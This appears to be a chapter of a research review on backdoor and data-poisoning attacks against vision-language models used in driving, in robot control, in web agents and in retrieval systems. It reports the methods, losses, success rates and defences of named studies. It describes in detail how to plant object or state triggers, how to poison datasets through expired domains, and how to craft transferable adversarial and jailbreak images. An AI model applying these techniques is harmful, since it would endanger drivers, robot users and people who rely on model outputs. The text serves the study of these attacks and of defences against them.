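*Physical Backdoor Attack can Jeopardize Driving with Vision-Large-Language Models* (Ni, Ye and colleagues, 2024) presented BadVLMDriver, an attack that makes a driving model recommend sudden braking or acceleration when a chosen object is in view. The attack requires control of training, since the attacker trains the model and supplies it to a car company.

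The researchers started with 3,000 front-camera frames from nuScenes, a public collection of driving recordings. They used an image-editing model to add a balloon to each frame, because photographing one on thousands of streets would take too long. They then asked the unpoisoned driving model for the safe action in each edited scene. A language model rewrote the answer, replacing only the action, so each false response still fits the details of its scene. For example, advice to slow down because of a traffic cone might become advice to brake suddenly because of the cone.

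To preserve normal behaviour, they paired every edited frame with a "replay", which is the original frame and the unpoisoned model's answer to it. Half of the 6,000 training examples were therefore poisoned. The training loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = \alpha \, \mathcal{L}_{backdoor} + (1-\alpha) \, \mathcal{L}_{replay}$$

where α sets how much weight the poisoned examples get. In tests with footballs and balloons, a model trained without the replays recommended the dangerous action for at least 96% of ordinary frames. The rewritten answers mattered too. When every poisoned example used the same fixed sentence, the model gave the dangerous advice for 35% to 83% of ordinary frames. With both measures in place, the rate stayed below 4%.

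The table gives success rates on another 1,000 nuScenes frames, with the objects again added by the image-editing model:

| Object | LLaVA-1.5: brake | LLaVA-1.5: accelerate | MiniGPT-4: brake | MiniGPT-4: accelerate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic cone | 89.3% | 87.6% | 74.2% | 66.8% |
| Balloon | 80.4% | 89.5% | 71.0% | 78.7% |
| Football | 70.5% | 65.2% | 67.4% | 66.4% |
| Rose | 67.6% | 70.1% | 57.1% | 60.7% |
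| Fire hydrant | 65.3% | 57.8% | 65.2% | 64.7% |

The same editing model made the training and test objects, so the backdoor may partly respond to traces of editing. A test on real photographs is better evidence. In that test, LLaVA-1.5 recommended sudden acceleration for 92% of 100 photographs of people with red balloons. Ni and colleagues also report 25 photographs each for cones and footballs. Some of the rates are 65% and 70%, which are impossible with 25 photographs, so either the counts or the rates must be inexact.

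The photographs show the objects at various distances, but Ni and colleagues do not report separate success rates for near and far objects. Their examples include successes at several distances and failures in cluttered scenes, such as one with many bicycles.

None of these tests used a real vehicle. The model answered questions about single images, so the results don't show whether it would keep recommending acceleration as the car approached, or whether the software controlling the speed would act on that recommendation.

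### Robots that fail when the trigger appears

A model that controls a robot arm typically outputs seven numbers at each step: three for the change in position, three for rotation and one for the gripper. OpenVLA, an open model with 7 billion parameters, divides the range of each number into 256 bins and represents each bin as a token, so its training resembles LLaVA's. The training examples are demonstrations, which record a robot's camera images and movements as it completes a task. Most of the studies below use LIBERO, a simulator with four main sets of tabletop tasks.

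*BadVLA* (2025) presents an attack that separates planting the trigger from preserving the robot's skills. The attacker first trains the part of the model that processes images, using this loss:

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \|f_\theta(x_i) - f_{ref}(x_i)\|^2 \;-\; \alpha \, \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \|f_\theta(x'_i) - f_\theta(x_i)\|^2$$

Here f_θ gives the features from the model being trained, f_ref gives those from a frozen copy of the original model, x is a clean input, and x′ is the same input with the trigger. The first term keeps clean features close to the original model's, and the second pushes triggered features away from clean ones. The average cosine similarity between clean and triggered features fell from 0.98 to 0.21. The attacker then freezes the part of the model that produces these features and trains the rest on clean data only. Because the rest is never trained on triggered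 features, the robot moves erratically when the trigger appears, in ways the attacker doesn't choose.

On LIBERO, the backdoored OpenVLA models completed 93% to 100% of tasks without a trigger, and 5% or fewer when a pixel block, a red mug or a red stick was present. In a different simulator, SpatialVLA, another open model, completed 70% of tasks without the trigger and none with it. All of these tests were simulated. The attacker must control training, and the attack has no poison rate in the usual sense because its first stage uses a triggered copy of every clean input.

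BadVLA also reports a test of ordinary data poisoning, which paired the trigger with random movements. The resulting models failed every task, with or without the trigger. This failure looks more like a bad training run than a limit of data poisoning, since a later attack succeeded by changing only the data.

An, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *FlowHijack*, attacked π0, a robot model that doesn't select movements as tokens. It uses flow matching, which starts with random numbers and gradually turns them into a short sequence of smooth movements. During training, the model sees a mixture of noise ε and the correct movements A, and learns the velocity that leads from one to the other:

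$$A^{\tau} = \tau A + (1-\tau)\varepsilon, \qquad u = A - \varepsilon$$

The time τ runs from 0, when there is only noise, to 1, when the movements are finished. If a noise value is 0.2 and the correct value is 1.0, the target velocity u is 0.8. When the trigger is present, the attacker replaces the correct value with a false one. A false value of 1.3 would raise u to 1.1.

The attacker applies this false target only in the first 40% of the process and uses another loss to keep the size of the velocity close to normal. In one example without that loss, the arm's speed spiked to about three times its usual peak. The false movements either send the arm to a fixed pose or add a small offset that makes it miss the object.

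An and colleagues argue that a small early error grows as the model completes the movements, but their results suggest later steps may also correct it. When they altered only the first 10% of the process, 23.9% of triggered tasks failed, compared with 100% when they altered the first 40%. The shorter window may also have been harder to learn.

The trigger can be an upside-down cup or an object in the background. The attacker controls training and poisons 10% of the demonstrations, or five of the 50 for each task. With the upside-down cup and the small offset, between 64.4% and 100% of tasks failed, depending on the LIBERO set. Without the trigger, the robot completed 82.8% to 98.8% of tasks, close to the unpoisoned model's 85.2% to 98.8%. The model had learned to recognise the cup's orientation as well as the cup itself. In a test on one set, only about 10% of tasks failed when the cup was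 upright or on its side, but the failure rate stayed at 95% or higher when the upside-down cup was moved or doubled in size.

An and colleagues also tried the attack on ten tasks with a physical Franka arm. They write that the robot consistently failed when the trigger was present, but they give no success rates.

### Making the robot perform a chosen task

In *AttackVLA*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025) found that existing attacks on robot models mostly made robots fail or freeze, so they developed BackdoorVLA, which makes a robot carry out a long sequence of movements chosen by the attacker. The attacker adds an object, such as a popcorn container, to the images in a demonstration, adds a trigger word to the instruction, and replaces the movements with those for another task. The attack requires only poisoned data, which made up 4% of the training set.

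The table gives averages over the four LIBERO sets:

| Model | Attacker's task completed, with trigger | Instructed task completed, without trigger |
|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 75.4% | 87.6% |
| SpatialVLA | 51.6% | 61.0% |
| π0-fast | 48.2% | 75.5% |

π0-fast is a version of π0 that represents movements as tokens. On LIBERO-10, which has varied tasks and few demonstrations of each, the average for the attacker's task was only 28.1%.

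As with chat assistants, words were the stronger triggers. Models trained with only the trigger word completed the attacker's task 66.7% of the time, compared with 46.2% for models trained with only the object. The object-only figure is more relevant to an attacker who can leave an object near a robot but can't change its instructions.

An and colleagues had expected text triggers to be weak in these models. When they added or removed a word in the instructions to an unpoisoned π0, it still did the same task. But an unpoisoned model has not been trained to react to a trigger word, so this result is weak evidence about what the model could learn from poisoned data.

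Li and colleagues tested the attack on a physical Franka arm running π0-fast. One backdoored model was meant to throw a piece of fried chicken in a rubbish bin, and another to put it on a plate. The robot completed the attacker's task 50% of the time with the trigger and its instructed task 60% of the time without it.

*Sparse Poison, Strong Hijack* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) achieved higher success rates with only 1% of the demonstrations poisoned. The attack is meant to make the robot pick up the trigger object and put it on a plate whenever the object appears, even though the robot's instruction hasn't changed. With so few poisoned demonstrations, the clean ones dominate training and can undo what the model learns from the poisoned ones. The attack addresses this in two ways, both of which require access to the model and control of training.

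The researchers first design the object by adjusting its texture, size and position in simulated images while keeping the robot model frozen. The aim is for the model to attend more to this object, attend less to the one named in the instruction, and predict the movements the attacker wants. They then train two sets of added weights, one on clean demonstrations and one on poisoned ones, and merge both into the model.

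They compared this method with BackdoorVLA and with GoBA, a 2025 attack that also uses a physical object to redirect a robot to another task. All three used 1% poisoned data in these tests:

| Model | GoBA: attacker's task | BackdoorVLA: attacker's task | Huang and colleagues: attacker's task | Huang and colleagues: clean-task success | Unpoisoned: clean-task success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 7.7% | 10.6% | 75.3% | 72.2% | 76.5% |
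| OpenVLA-OFT | 17.2% | 16.8% | 79.0% | 93.2% | 97.1% |
| π0 | 13.3% | 17.9% | 78.3% | 91.1% | 94.2% |
| π0.5 | 13.9% | 16.6% | 80.3% | 93.2% | 96.9% |

These are again averages over the four LIBERO sets. The unpoisoned rates come from other publications and may reflect slightly different test conditions.

The design of the object contributed most to the attack's success. In one test on OpenVLA-OFT, the full attack succeeded 86.4% of the time. The rate fell to 20.4% with an ordinary object, but only to 68.8% when clean and poisoned demonstrations updated the same weights. This suggests that an attacker with a copy of the model might often succeed by contributing only data, though Huang and colleagues did not test this.

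### Failure compared with the attacker's task

A robot can fail its instructed task without doing what the attacker wanted. On one LIBERO set, GoBA made OpenVLA-OFT fail 94.2% of its tasks, but the robot completed the attacker's task only 35.6% of the time. In a stage-by-stage test on another set, all three attacks nearly always made the robot approach the trigger object, but the weaker ones failed more often at later stages. GoBA's completion rate fell by about 50 percentage points between lifting the object and releasing it.

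Failure rates also include tasks that the robot would have failed anyway. An unpoisoned OpenVLA failed 32.3% of its tasks on average when the trigger object was in the scene. In *AttackVLA*'s tests of BackdoorVLA, SpatialVLA completed at most 23% of LIBERO-10 tasks without the trigger. Such a model could fail almost 80% of its tasks even if an attack had no effect.

Huang and colleagues found the same gap on a physical robot, an AgileX PiPER arm running π0.5. They trained it on 200 clean demonstrations and two poisoned ones for each of four tasks. When a blue cup appeared, the robot failed its instructed task in 72 of 80 trials, but it put the cup on the plate, as the attacker intended, in only 46 (57.5%, with a margin of error of about 11 points). Without the cup, it completed its instructed task in 48 of 80 trials, compared with 50 for an unpoisoned model.

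Putting a cup on a plate is harmless, so these tests measure the attacker's control over the robot rather than harm. A robot that simply fails at its task can also be dangerous, for instance if it drops something heavy near a person. But an attacker who can choose the whole sequence of movements can plan the harm, if they can first demonstrate those movements.

### Triggers in the robot's own state

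A robot's readings of its own body can also trigger a backdoor, without any object in view. In *When Backdoors Can Be Switched Off*, Syeda and Elmahallawy (2026) used a slightly altered reading of an arm's starting pose and a marker word in the instruction as the combined trigger. A different word switches the backdoor off, even when the altered reading is present. The training data pairs the same reading with harmful movements for one word and normal movements for the other, so the model has to rely on the word.

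This attack needs only poisoned data, but it has to poison 20% of the demonstrations. On SmolVLA, a small robot model, the predicted movement matched the attacker's target in 66% to 67% of tests with the first word and never with the second. With a version that also required a pattern in the image, it matched in 63% to 71% of tests. Models poisoned with these two versions completed 83% to 91% of clean tasks. On OpenVLA in LIBERO, the predicted movement matched the attacker's target only 24% to 50% of the time with these versions.

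These rates cover only the first predicted movement on recorded images, so they don't measure completed attacks. Syeda and Elmahallawy also show a physical robot drifting away from an object and returning to normal, but they scripted those movements instead of running a poisoned model. To use the backdoor, an attacker would have to change the robot's instructions and state readings, which is harder than leaving a mug on a table.

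*STEPTRIGGER* (Zhang, Obidov and Yang, 2026) uses the way a walking robot's feet touch the ground as the trigger. It simulates a four-legged Unitree Go1 whose planner, a fine-tuned Qwen3-VL, chooses where to walk. After the robot crosses a patch of small stones, the planner is meant to send it toward a blue cylinder that represents a person. Walls and sudden stops can produce similar readings, so the training data includes 800 such cases with normal responses.

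The attacker only needs to poison the data. True triggers made up 124 of the 2,686 collected examples (4.6%), and the researchers raised that share to 30% by repeating each one six times and removing some of the other examples. The planner chose the attacker's destination in 61 of 80 tests with the trigger, 6 of 80 with false alarms and 1 of 80 in normal walking.

The 80 triggered tests are described as held out, but the training set used all 124 true triggers in the collection, so it is unclear where the test examples came from. The planner also receives a map, so if the stones were always in the same place, it might have learned their location instead of the feel of the ground. Zhang and colleagues saw the simulated robot turn toward the cylinder in some complete runs, but they did not measure how often this happened.

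### Defences tested on driving and robot models

Further training on 3,000 clean driving examples reduced BadVLMDriver's success rate to about zero when the trigger was a football. Ni and colleagues argue that this is too much work for a company that bought a model to avoid training one. That may be true for some companies, but 3,000 examples is a small dataset for a car manufacturer.

The same defence was much weaker for robots:

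| Attack and LIBERO set | Clean training | Attack success: before → after | Clean-task success: before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% attack, Spatial | 5,000 steps | 86.4% → 73.4% | 95.2% → 90.2% |
| FlowHijack with fixed pose, Goal | 10,000 steps | 100% → 67.7% | 94.0% → 94.7% |
| FlowHijack with fixed pose, Spatial | 10,000 steps | 73.3% → 55.6% | 95.8% → 96.1% |

Success means completing the attacker's task in the first row and failing the instructed task in the other two. *BadVLA* reports that its backdoor survived fine-tuning on new tasks, and its scores imply that the robot still failed every triggered task. The attack's second stage already trains on clean data with the vision part frozen, which makes this result less surprising. Retraining the vision part might be a better defense.

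Compressing or blurring images does little when the trigger is a whole object, such as a mug, because the object remains recognisable. Heavy JPEG compression hardly affected BadVLA. Milder compression and blurring reduced the 1% attack's success rate from 86.4% to 75.2% and 72.6% respectively, and made the robot slightly worse at its normal tasks. In *AttackVLA*, adding random noise to images had no effect on BackdoorVLA. A language model that checked instructions for trigger words lowered the attack's average success rate on OpenVLA from 75.4% to 54.7%. A protective prompt lowered it to zero but stopped the robot from completing any normal tasks.

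Another defence is to monitor the robot's movements. An and colleagues rejected any sequence that ended more than 10 centimetres from the task's target. This reduced the success rate of FlowHijack's fixed-pose attack from 100% to 17.8%. The success rate of its small-offset attack fell only to 82.2%, because the arm still ended close to the target.

A detector that looks for unusual individual movements missed most inputs triggered by Syeda and Elmahallawy's two switchable attacks, flagging 1% to 18% of them on SmolVLA. Comparing the overall distribution of movements did detect the attacks, as did repeating the same triggered input to see whether the bad movement returned. But a defender can use the repetition test only after encountering the trigger. Syeda and Elmahallawy point out that newer robot defences search camera images for signs of a trigger, so they would miss one that consists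 only of joint readings and words.

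## How poisoned training images differ from adversarial images at inference

An attacker can also fool a vision-language model without changing its training data, by using an adversarial image, which has small pixel changes that make the trained model misinterpret it. The attacker often computes these changes the same way as for a poisoned training image, by steering a vision encoder's output. But an adversarial image is part of a query and affects one answer, while a poisoned image is part of the training set and changes the model.

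### The same pixel search in opposite directions

Suppose that a user has a photograph x of Donald Trump, and the attacker wants the model to give the false answer y_adv, "Joe Biden". With ℓ for the loss on one example, θ for the model's weights and δ for the pixel changes, the attacker at inference solves

$$\min_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} \; \ell(x + \delta, \; y_{adv}; \; \theta)$$

while the poisoner solves

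$$\min_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} \; \ell(x, \; y_{adv}; \; \theta_\delta)$$

An attacker at inference changes the user's photograph but not the model's weights. A poisoner instead makes changes δ to training images, so that the developer who trains on them gets weights θ_δ, and the user's photograph needs no alteration.

In practice, both attackers often match features instead. Li, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Paradigm Collaborative Adversarial Attack Against Multi-Modal Large Language Models*, alter a source image until a surrogate model gives it features like those of a target image, while limiting how much each pixel changes. Shadowcast uses the same kind of search with the images' roles swapped. To make a model call Trump "Biden", an attacker at inference alters a picture of Trump until its features match Biden's, whereas Shadowcast alters a picture of Biden until its features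 match Trump's. An unpoisoned model should therefore misread the Shadowcast image as Trump, which helps the attacker only after a model trains on that image paired with a text about Biden.

### Reach, timing and duration

| | Adversarial image at inference | Poisoned training image, no trigger |
|---|---|---|
| What the attacker changes | The image in a query | The model's weights |
| Who gets the false answer | Anyone whose query includes the altered image | Anyone who asks about the targeted subject |
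| What access the attacker needs | A surrogate or the model's weights, and a way to put the image in front of the model | A surrogate or some of the model's weights, and a way into the training data |
| When the attacker must act | After the model exists, before the query | Before training |
| How long the effect lasts | As long as people use the image and the model still misreads it | Until the developer repairs or replaces the model |
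| What a defender can inspect | The image in each query | The training set and the finished model |

A defender at inference can inspect the harmful image itself, but must check every query, usually within seconds. A developer can spend weeks checking a training set for poisoned images. Once a poisoned model is in use, though, inspecting queries won't reveal the attack, because a user's photograph of Trump contains nothing suspicious.

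Backdoors with an added trigger share features of both poisoned training images and adversarial images at inference. ImgTrojan, for example, needs both a poisoned training run and one particular photograph in the query. Its effect persists in the model like that of other poisons, but, as with an adversarial image, only queries containing that photograph are affected.

### Adversarial images that reach innocent users

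Xu and colleagues argue that only poisoning of vision-language models combines wide reach, stealth and misleading text. They accept that attacks on these models at inference can be stealthy and produce misleading text, but argue that such attacks lack wide reach. In jailbreaking, for example, the attacker is the person who sends the harmful prompt.

People also give models pictures that someone else made. In *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?* (2026), GPT, Gemini and Claude models, used through their normal browser interfaces, describe an altered image of a panda as a dog and an altered image of a pizza in terms of elephants. These are selected examples, but a user who copied such a picture from a website would get the false description without doing anything unusual.

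Web agents, which browse and click on a user's behalf, make this easier because they look at whatever is on the page. *Adversarial Images Hijack Web Agents from Visual Grounding to Browser Execution* (2026) tests an attacker who controls one image on a page and can change its pixel values by up to 16 out of 255. The attacker computes the changes once, and the same image must then work on tasks that weren't used to make it. *AgentHijack* (2026) studies agents that operate a whole computer. The user gives the agent a harmless task, and the attacker places a patch on a web page the agent may visit. An attack counts as successful only if it leaves a harmful result on the computer, such as a changed configuration file or a stopped service.

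The evidence that people overlook such images is limited. In a study for *MIRAGE* (2026), 30 participants each compared ten pairs of screenshots and chose the one in each pair that looked malicious. They chose MIRAGE's altered page in only 8 of the 300 comparisons. But the other page in each pair came from a competing attack, so the result shows that MIRAGE is less conspicuous than its competitors, not that people would find its page normal.

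Both attacks can therefore reach many users. Poisoning also lets an attacker influence how a model responds to pictures the attacker has never touched. For example, an altered image on a website doesn't affect a driver who photographs their own dashboard, but a model poisoned to misinterpret engine lights can mislead them. However, a poison affects only models trained on it, while a single adversarial image posted online can mislead several companies' models at once.

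### Jailbreak images that failed to transfer

An image posted online has to work on models other than the surrogate. This seemed almost impossible for a long time for jailbreak images, which make a model comply with harmful requests.

Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues (2024), in *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models*, tested image jailbreaks on more than 40 open models. Every image worked on the model they optimised it against, within about 500 search steps, but had little or no effect on other models, even those with the same vision encoder or language model. When they optimised one image against eight models together, it worked on all eight but none outside the group.

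Adversarial images transferred to some extent between near-copies. Four models started from identical parts and trained on overlapping data. An image made for one raised the others' score for harmful, useful answers from about 15% to between 40% and 60%, compared with 87.5% on the attacked model. Further training weakened the effect. An image made for a model after one pass through its data scored about 40% on the same model after three passes, compared with about 30% without an attack. Strong transfer required optimising against eight models closely related to the target, which few attackers would have.

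Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Adversarial Transfer*, proposed an explanation. Two models can compute the same function while arranging their internal features differently. Suppose that one model's output is w · φ(x), where φ(x) is a list of H features and w is a list of weights. Another model rotates the features and adjusts its weights to compensate, so both give the same answer to every input. If an attacker adds δ directly to the features, the output changes by

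$$w \cdot \delta \;\; \text{in the attacked model, and} \;\; w \cdot (Q\delta) \;\; \text{in the other}$$

where Q is the rotation. If Q is random, the average size of the effect on the other model is about √(2/πH) of the original effect. With 4,096 features this is about 1.2%, and it is as likely to push the output the wrong way as the right way.

Gupta and colleagues argue that an image acts on the language model much like such a δ, because each model's connector arranges image features in its own way. In their tests, no two models had similar features after the connector. When they bypassed the connector and optimised the language model's input vectors directly, the attack transferred. The proof covers only models that differ by a linear change of features, so it is an analogy for real models, but the connector experiment supports that analogy.

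In *Toward Universal and Transferable Jailbreak Attacks on Vision-Language Models*, Cui, Li and colleagues (2026) made a single jailbreak image using one surrogate model and report that it worked on other models more often than earlier jailbreak images did. The commercial models they tested, GPT-4.1 nano, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and Claude 3 Haiku, are small and now old, so the results are weak evidence about the strongest current models.

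### Images that commercial models misdescribe

Attacks that make a model misdescribe a picture transfer to other models much better than attacks that make it drop its refusals. This is plausible because encoders learn to group pictures by what they show, so a change that makes a dog look like a panda to several encoders will probably work on another. A jailbreak also has to push the language model into a particular behaviour, through a connector that the attacker hasn't seen.

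Jia, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs*, present an attack called IAU-FOA that builds on this. It minimises the total feature distance over several public encoders at once:

$$\min_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} \; \sum_{m=1}^{M} D_m\big(F_m(x_s + \delta), \; F_m(x_t)\big)$$

F_m is one of the M encoders, x_s is the picture to alter, x_t is the picture to imitate, and D_m is a measure of distance. D_m compares the images as a whole and matches groups of local features. The search varies brightness and colour balance at each step so that the changes to x_s don't depend on how one encoder handles these properties.

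In August 2026, Jia and colleagues tested 1,000 pairs of pictures on five commercial models, with a pixel budget of 16. They asked each model to describe the altered picture and the target picture, and had GPT-4o score how similar the two descriptions were. A score of at least 0.5 out of 1 counted as success. The table compares their attack with MPCAttack, the method from Li, Xu and colleagues:

| Model | MPCAttack | IAU-FOA |
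|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 25.0% | 55.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 31.5% | 61.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 29.9% | 59.6% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 68.3% | 75.6% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 71.3% | 81.2% |

Resistance in one version of a model doesn't seem to carry over to later versions. In its own tests, MPCAttack succeeded on 88.0% of pictures with GPT-5 but only 8.2% with Claude 3.5. The two studies used different pictures, so comparing their results gives only a rough estimate of how much Claude's rate changed. *One Attack to Fool Them All* (2026), which presents another transferable attack, warns that results can also change when a company updates its service.

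Compressing the image gives little protection. In a smaller test with 100 pairs on six other commercial models, JPEG compression lowered IAU-FOA's average success rate from 85.5% to 80.3%. The most effective of six defences, a learned purifier called DISCO, lowered it to 58.7%.

These rates are higher than most of those for Jian and Yang's transferred poisons, which ranged from 12.5% to 59%. The comparison is uneven because IAU-FOA allows twice the pixel change and only has to change one description, whereas a poison has to change how the model answers about new photographs. Still, Jian and Yang used a single surrogate, and an attacker might get better transfer by making poisons against several encoders in the same way.

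### An image that activates a text backdoor

Text triggers are the most reliable kind of backdoor trigger, but someone has to type them. *Under the Skin* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a way around this called backdoor infection. The model already has a backdoor that responds to a word. The attacker, who knows the word and has the model's weights, alters an image so that it activates the backdoor even though the user's question doesn't contain the word.

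The argument is that self-attention, the mechanism that combines the vectors in the language model's input, treats image vectors and word embeddings alike. If the backdoor responds to the trigger word's embedding τ anywhere in the sequence, an image vector equal to τ should activate it too. The attacker therefore looks for pixel changes δ such that

$$C\big(F(x + \delta)\big)_i \approx \tau$$

for some position i, where F is the vision encoder and C the connector. The accompanying proof assumes that one can run the encoder and connector backwards to find an exact match. Real ones don't allow this, so the attacker searches by gradient. The search skips the language model, which saves most of the computation in large models.

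Wang and colleagues planted 16 text backdoors in each of 13 models by fine-tuning on text alone. They then scored how much of the text trigger's effect the image reproduced. If the model gives the attacker's answer 10% of the time without a trigger, 50% with the word and 30% with the image, the score is 0.5. Most scores were above zero, which requires only some increase over the rate without a trigger. Several were above 1, which means the image worked better than the word. The paper also describes the strength of an infection as the share of image vectors replaced with the trigger's, so these scores seem to test the shared-embedding argument more than the search for pixels.

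Wang and colleagues ran the pixel search for up to 500 steps on 100 ordinary photographs for each of eight backdoored models. It found a working image for all 100 photographs on the 13-billion-parameter LLaVA-1.6, and for 83 and 48 on two small InternVL-3 models. It succeeded with only 4 photographs on two other models, and with none on the remaining three.

A developer might test images, find no visual trigger and wrongly conclude that the image input is safe. Removing the text backdoor should also stop the image from triggering the attacker's answer, because this attack depends on the backdoor. Models that process images through separate cross-attention layers may be more resistant, but the evidence is preliminary.

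### Poisoned images in a retrieval store

Some systems use retrieval-augmented generation, looking up stored images and giving them to the model as evidence. An attacker who adds an image to the store changes neither the model's weights nor the user's input. Anyone whose question retrieves that image gets a false answer until someone deletes the image, which requires no retraining.

*Vis-Poison* (Liang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses visible edits instead of hidden noise. For a question about how many toes a rooster has, the attacker could edit the foot in a real photograph. The rest of the picture stays the same, so the system still retrieves it for questions about roosters, and an automatic caption probably won't mention the toes. The attacker needs no access to the system's models.

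With 30,000 images in the store, the system retrieved the edited image and gave the attacker's answer in 40.16% to 65.40% of cases, depending on the models and the store. These rates exclude the edits that failed an initial check, about 27%. The stores also consisted of general photographs, so there were few unedited pictures of the same subject for the system to retrieve instead.

Even when a model could answer correctly without any image, the edited picture changed its answer to the attacker's 62.4% of the time on average. An image-forgery detector blocked 3.89% of the edited pictures, and a check of their captions blocked 22.78%. When the edited image ranked first, retrieving three images instead of one lowered the attack's success rate from 70.6% to 63.1%.

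*FAIRP* (Ju, Chen and colleagues, 2026) again uses hidden pixel changes. It alters pictures unrelated to a question until their features match those of the question and its accompanying image, so they outrank the useful evidence in retrieval. An extra loss keeps the automatic captions accurate, so each stored record looks correct but irrelevant. The attacker needs the weights of the retrieval system's image encoder and of the captioning model.

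The store held 481,782 records, and the system retrieved three for each question. FAIRP succeeded 77.6% of the time on average with three poisoned pictures per question, and 51.6% with three shared by a whole category of questions. These rates cover only questions that the model had answered correctly with retrieval and incorrectly without it, and any wrong answer counts as a success. In the tests with separate pictures per question, retrieval had raised average accuracy from 17.4% to 30.4%, and the poisoned pictures lowered it to about 17%. FAIRP therefore mostly cancels the benefit of retrieval, whereas Vis-Poison can introduce a specific falsehood that the attacker chose.

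FAIRP's poisoned pictures hardly transfer between retrieval encoders. With a different encoder, a picture appeared among the top three results only 3% of the time. Ju and colleagues optimised the pictures against a single encoder, and a picture that is only somewhat close to the question won't outrank hundreds of thousands of other records.

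## Why multimodal training data is hard to vet

Most developers who train on outside data do some checking first, but the largest visual instruction sets now contain tens of millions of examples from hundreds of older collections. The usual checks are for broken files, bad formatting and captions that don't fit the image, and a clean-label poison has none of these faults.

### Where instruction data comes from

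Two papers on selecting training data describe LLaVA-1.5's instruction set. *DICS* (2026) reports 665,298 examples, mostly conversations written by language models, and *OnceSelect* (2026) counts 624,610 examples with a usable image. According to *From Pixels to Prompts* (2026), an overview of vision-language models, the usual method is to have a strong "teacher" model such as GPT-4 write instructions and responses for images from the web. Other collections reuse datasets that researchers built for narrower purposes. Vision-FLAN, for example, has about 186,000 human-annotated examples from 191 academic tasks.

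Newer collections often merge older ones. *FineVision* (Wiedmann, Zohar and colleagues, 2025) combined more than 200 public datasets into 24.3 million samples with 17.3 million images. The data came from wherever its creators had posted it, including the dataset-sharing site Hugging Face, Google Drive folders, GitHub and project websites, and some of it came from individual users' accounts. Claude helped convert each dataset to a common format, and people reviewed every conversion script and a random sample of its output. The reviewers mainly checked that the conversion had kept the source's annotations and formatted them properly. Poisoned data already in the source would pass this check, because a correct conversion copies it.

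*LLaVA-OneVision-1.5* (2025) likewise built its 22 million instruction examples from existing sets. *LLaVA-OneVision-2* reuses them "as-is" and adds FineVision, so it would probably inherit any poison that the earlier teams missed. *InternVideo3* (2026), a video model, uses about 7.2 million fine-tuning samples, mostly from standard public datasets or earlier instruction sets. With this much reuse, an attacker who poisons one popular source can reach several models without knowing who will train them.

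For an earlier training stage, *LLaVA-OneVision-1.5* uses 85 million images, many from web collections such as COYO-700M and DataComp-1B. A captioning model wrote new captions for all of them. Recaptioning protects against false captions, but it could help a clean-label attacker. If the captioning model still recognised Joe Biden in an altered photograph of him, it would write the truthful text that the attacker needs. A captioning model that used the encoder the attacker targeted would more likely describe Donald Trump, and the pair would be harmless. These predictions follow from how feature collision works, but confirming them would take an experiment.

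### Routes into the training set

The largest web collections contain links to images, not the images themselves. *The Algorithmic Gaze of Image Quality Assessment* (2026) describes how the non-profit LAION compiled the 5.86 billion pairs of LAION-5B by extracting image links and their alternative text from archived web pages. A developer downloads the images from those links, perhaps years later, when someone else may own the websites.

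In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (2023), Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues showed how to exploit this delay. The attacker searches the public list of links for expired domains, buys those that cost least per image, and serves new pictures from the old addresses. For $60 a year, an attacker could have controlled at least 0.01% of LAION-400M, or about 40,000 images. The researchers bought some of these domains and returned only error messages. From the requests they received over six months, they estimated that they could have poisoned more than 800 downloads of the ten datasets they studied.

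An attacker who buys domains that host a dataset's images can replace the images but can't edit their captions, so they have to choose domains whose captions suit the attack. To poison a model with altered pictures of Biden, for instance, they could buy domains whose images already have captions about Biden. Carlini and colleagues tested this by replacing 1,000 images in their own copy of LAION-400M, or 0.00025% of the set, and training a CLIP-style model on it. The model misclassified a chosen image as the attacker wanted in 60% of cases. In a separate test, the attack made an image-safety filter classify a chosen harmless image as unsafe more than 90% of the time.

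They also describe a way to poison datasets built from Wikipedia. Editors usually undo vandalism within minutes, but Wikipedia publishes copies of the whole site on a predictable schedule. An attacker who edits a page just before the copying process reaches it can get the edit into the permanent copy, even if an editor soon removes it from the live page.

Neither method works directly on an instruction set that developers download as finished files. Buying a domain can still affect such a set earlier, when someone collects the images for one of its parts. DenseFusion-1M, for example, pairs about a million images from LAION-5B with detailed model-written descriptions. More simply, an attacker could publish a useful dataset containing a few poisoned examples and wait for others to merge it into larger ones. An attacker could also compromise the teacher model so that it writes false responses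 about clean images.

Cryptographic hashes, short codes that change whenever a file changes, can protect against the domain attack. The dataset's maintainer publishes a hash for each image, and the downloader discards any image that no longer matches. Carlini and colleagues report that six of the ten datasets adopted integrity checks after they warned the maintainers. But websites also resize and re-encode images for innocent reasons. By August 2022, a strict check would have discarded about 45% of LAION-400M, because 183 million of its images had changed noticeably since the dataset's release. Hashes also don't help if an image was already poisoned when the maintainer hashed it.

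### Known incidents

Carlini and colleagues searched for signs that someone had already used the domain attack. In CC3M, a set of about 3 million captioned web images, they found one domain whose new owner had replaced the pictures, but only with advertisements. They found no suspicious domain in LAION-400M. The search covered two datasets up to 2022 and could detect only this attack, so it doesn't show whether anyone has poisoned a dataset by uploading bad examples.

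Artists have openly tried to spoil training data. *Between Randomness and Arbitrariness* (2024) recounts that after the release of the image generator Stable Diffusion, artists on the website ArtStation protested by uploading pictures that said "NoAI", partly to taint future training sets, but it doesn't report any effect on a model. Artists have also downloaded the image-altering tool Nightshade in large numbers, so pictures altered with it are probably already in some web collections.

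The clearest example of a backdoor in a real multimodal dataset seems to have been an accident. *Detecting Backdoor Samples in Contrastive Language Image Pretraining* (2025) tested a filter on CC3M, a widely used dataset, and found a repeated picture of a birthday cake that had gone unnoticed for years. The researchers suspected that models had learned it as a trigger. They recovered the cake pattern from their own CLIP model and from a publicly released model trained on CC12M, a larger dataset of the same kind.

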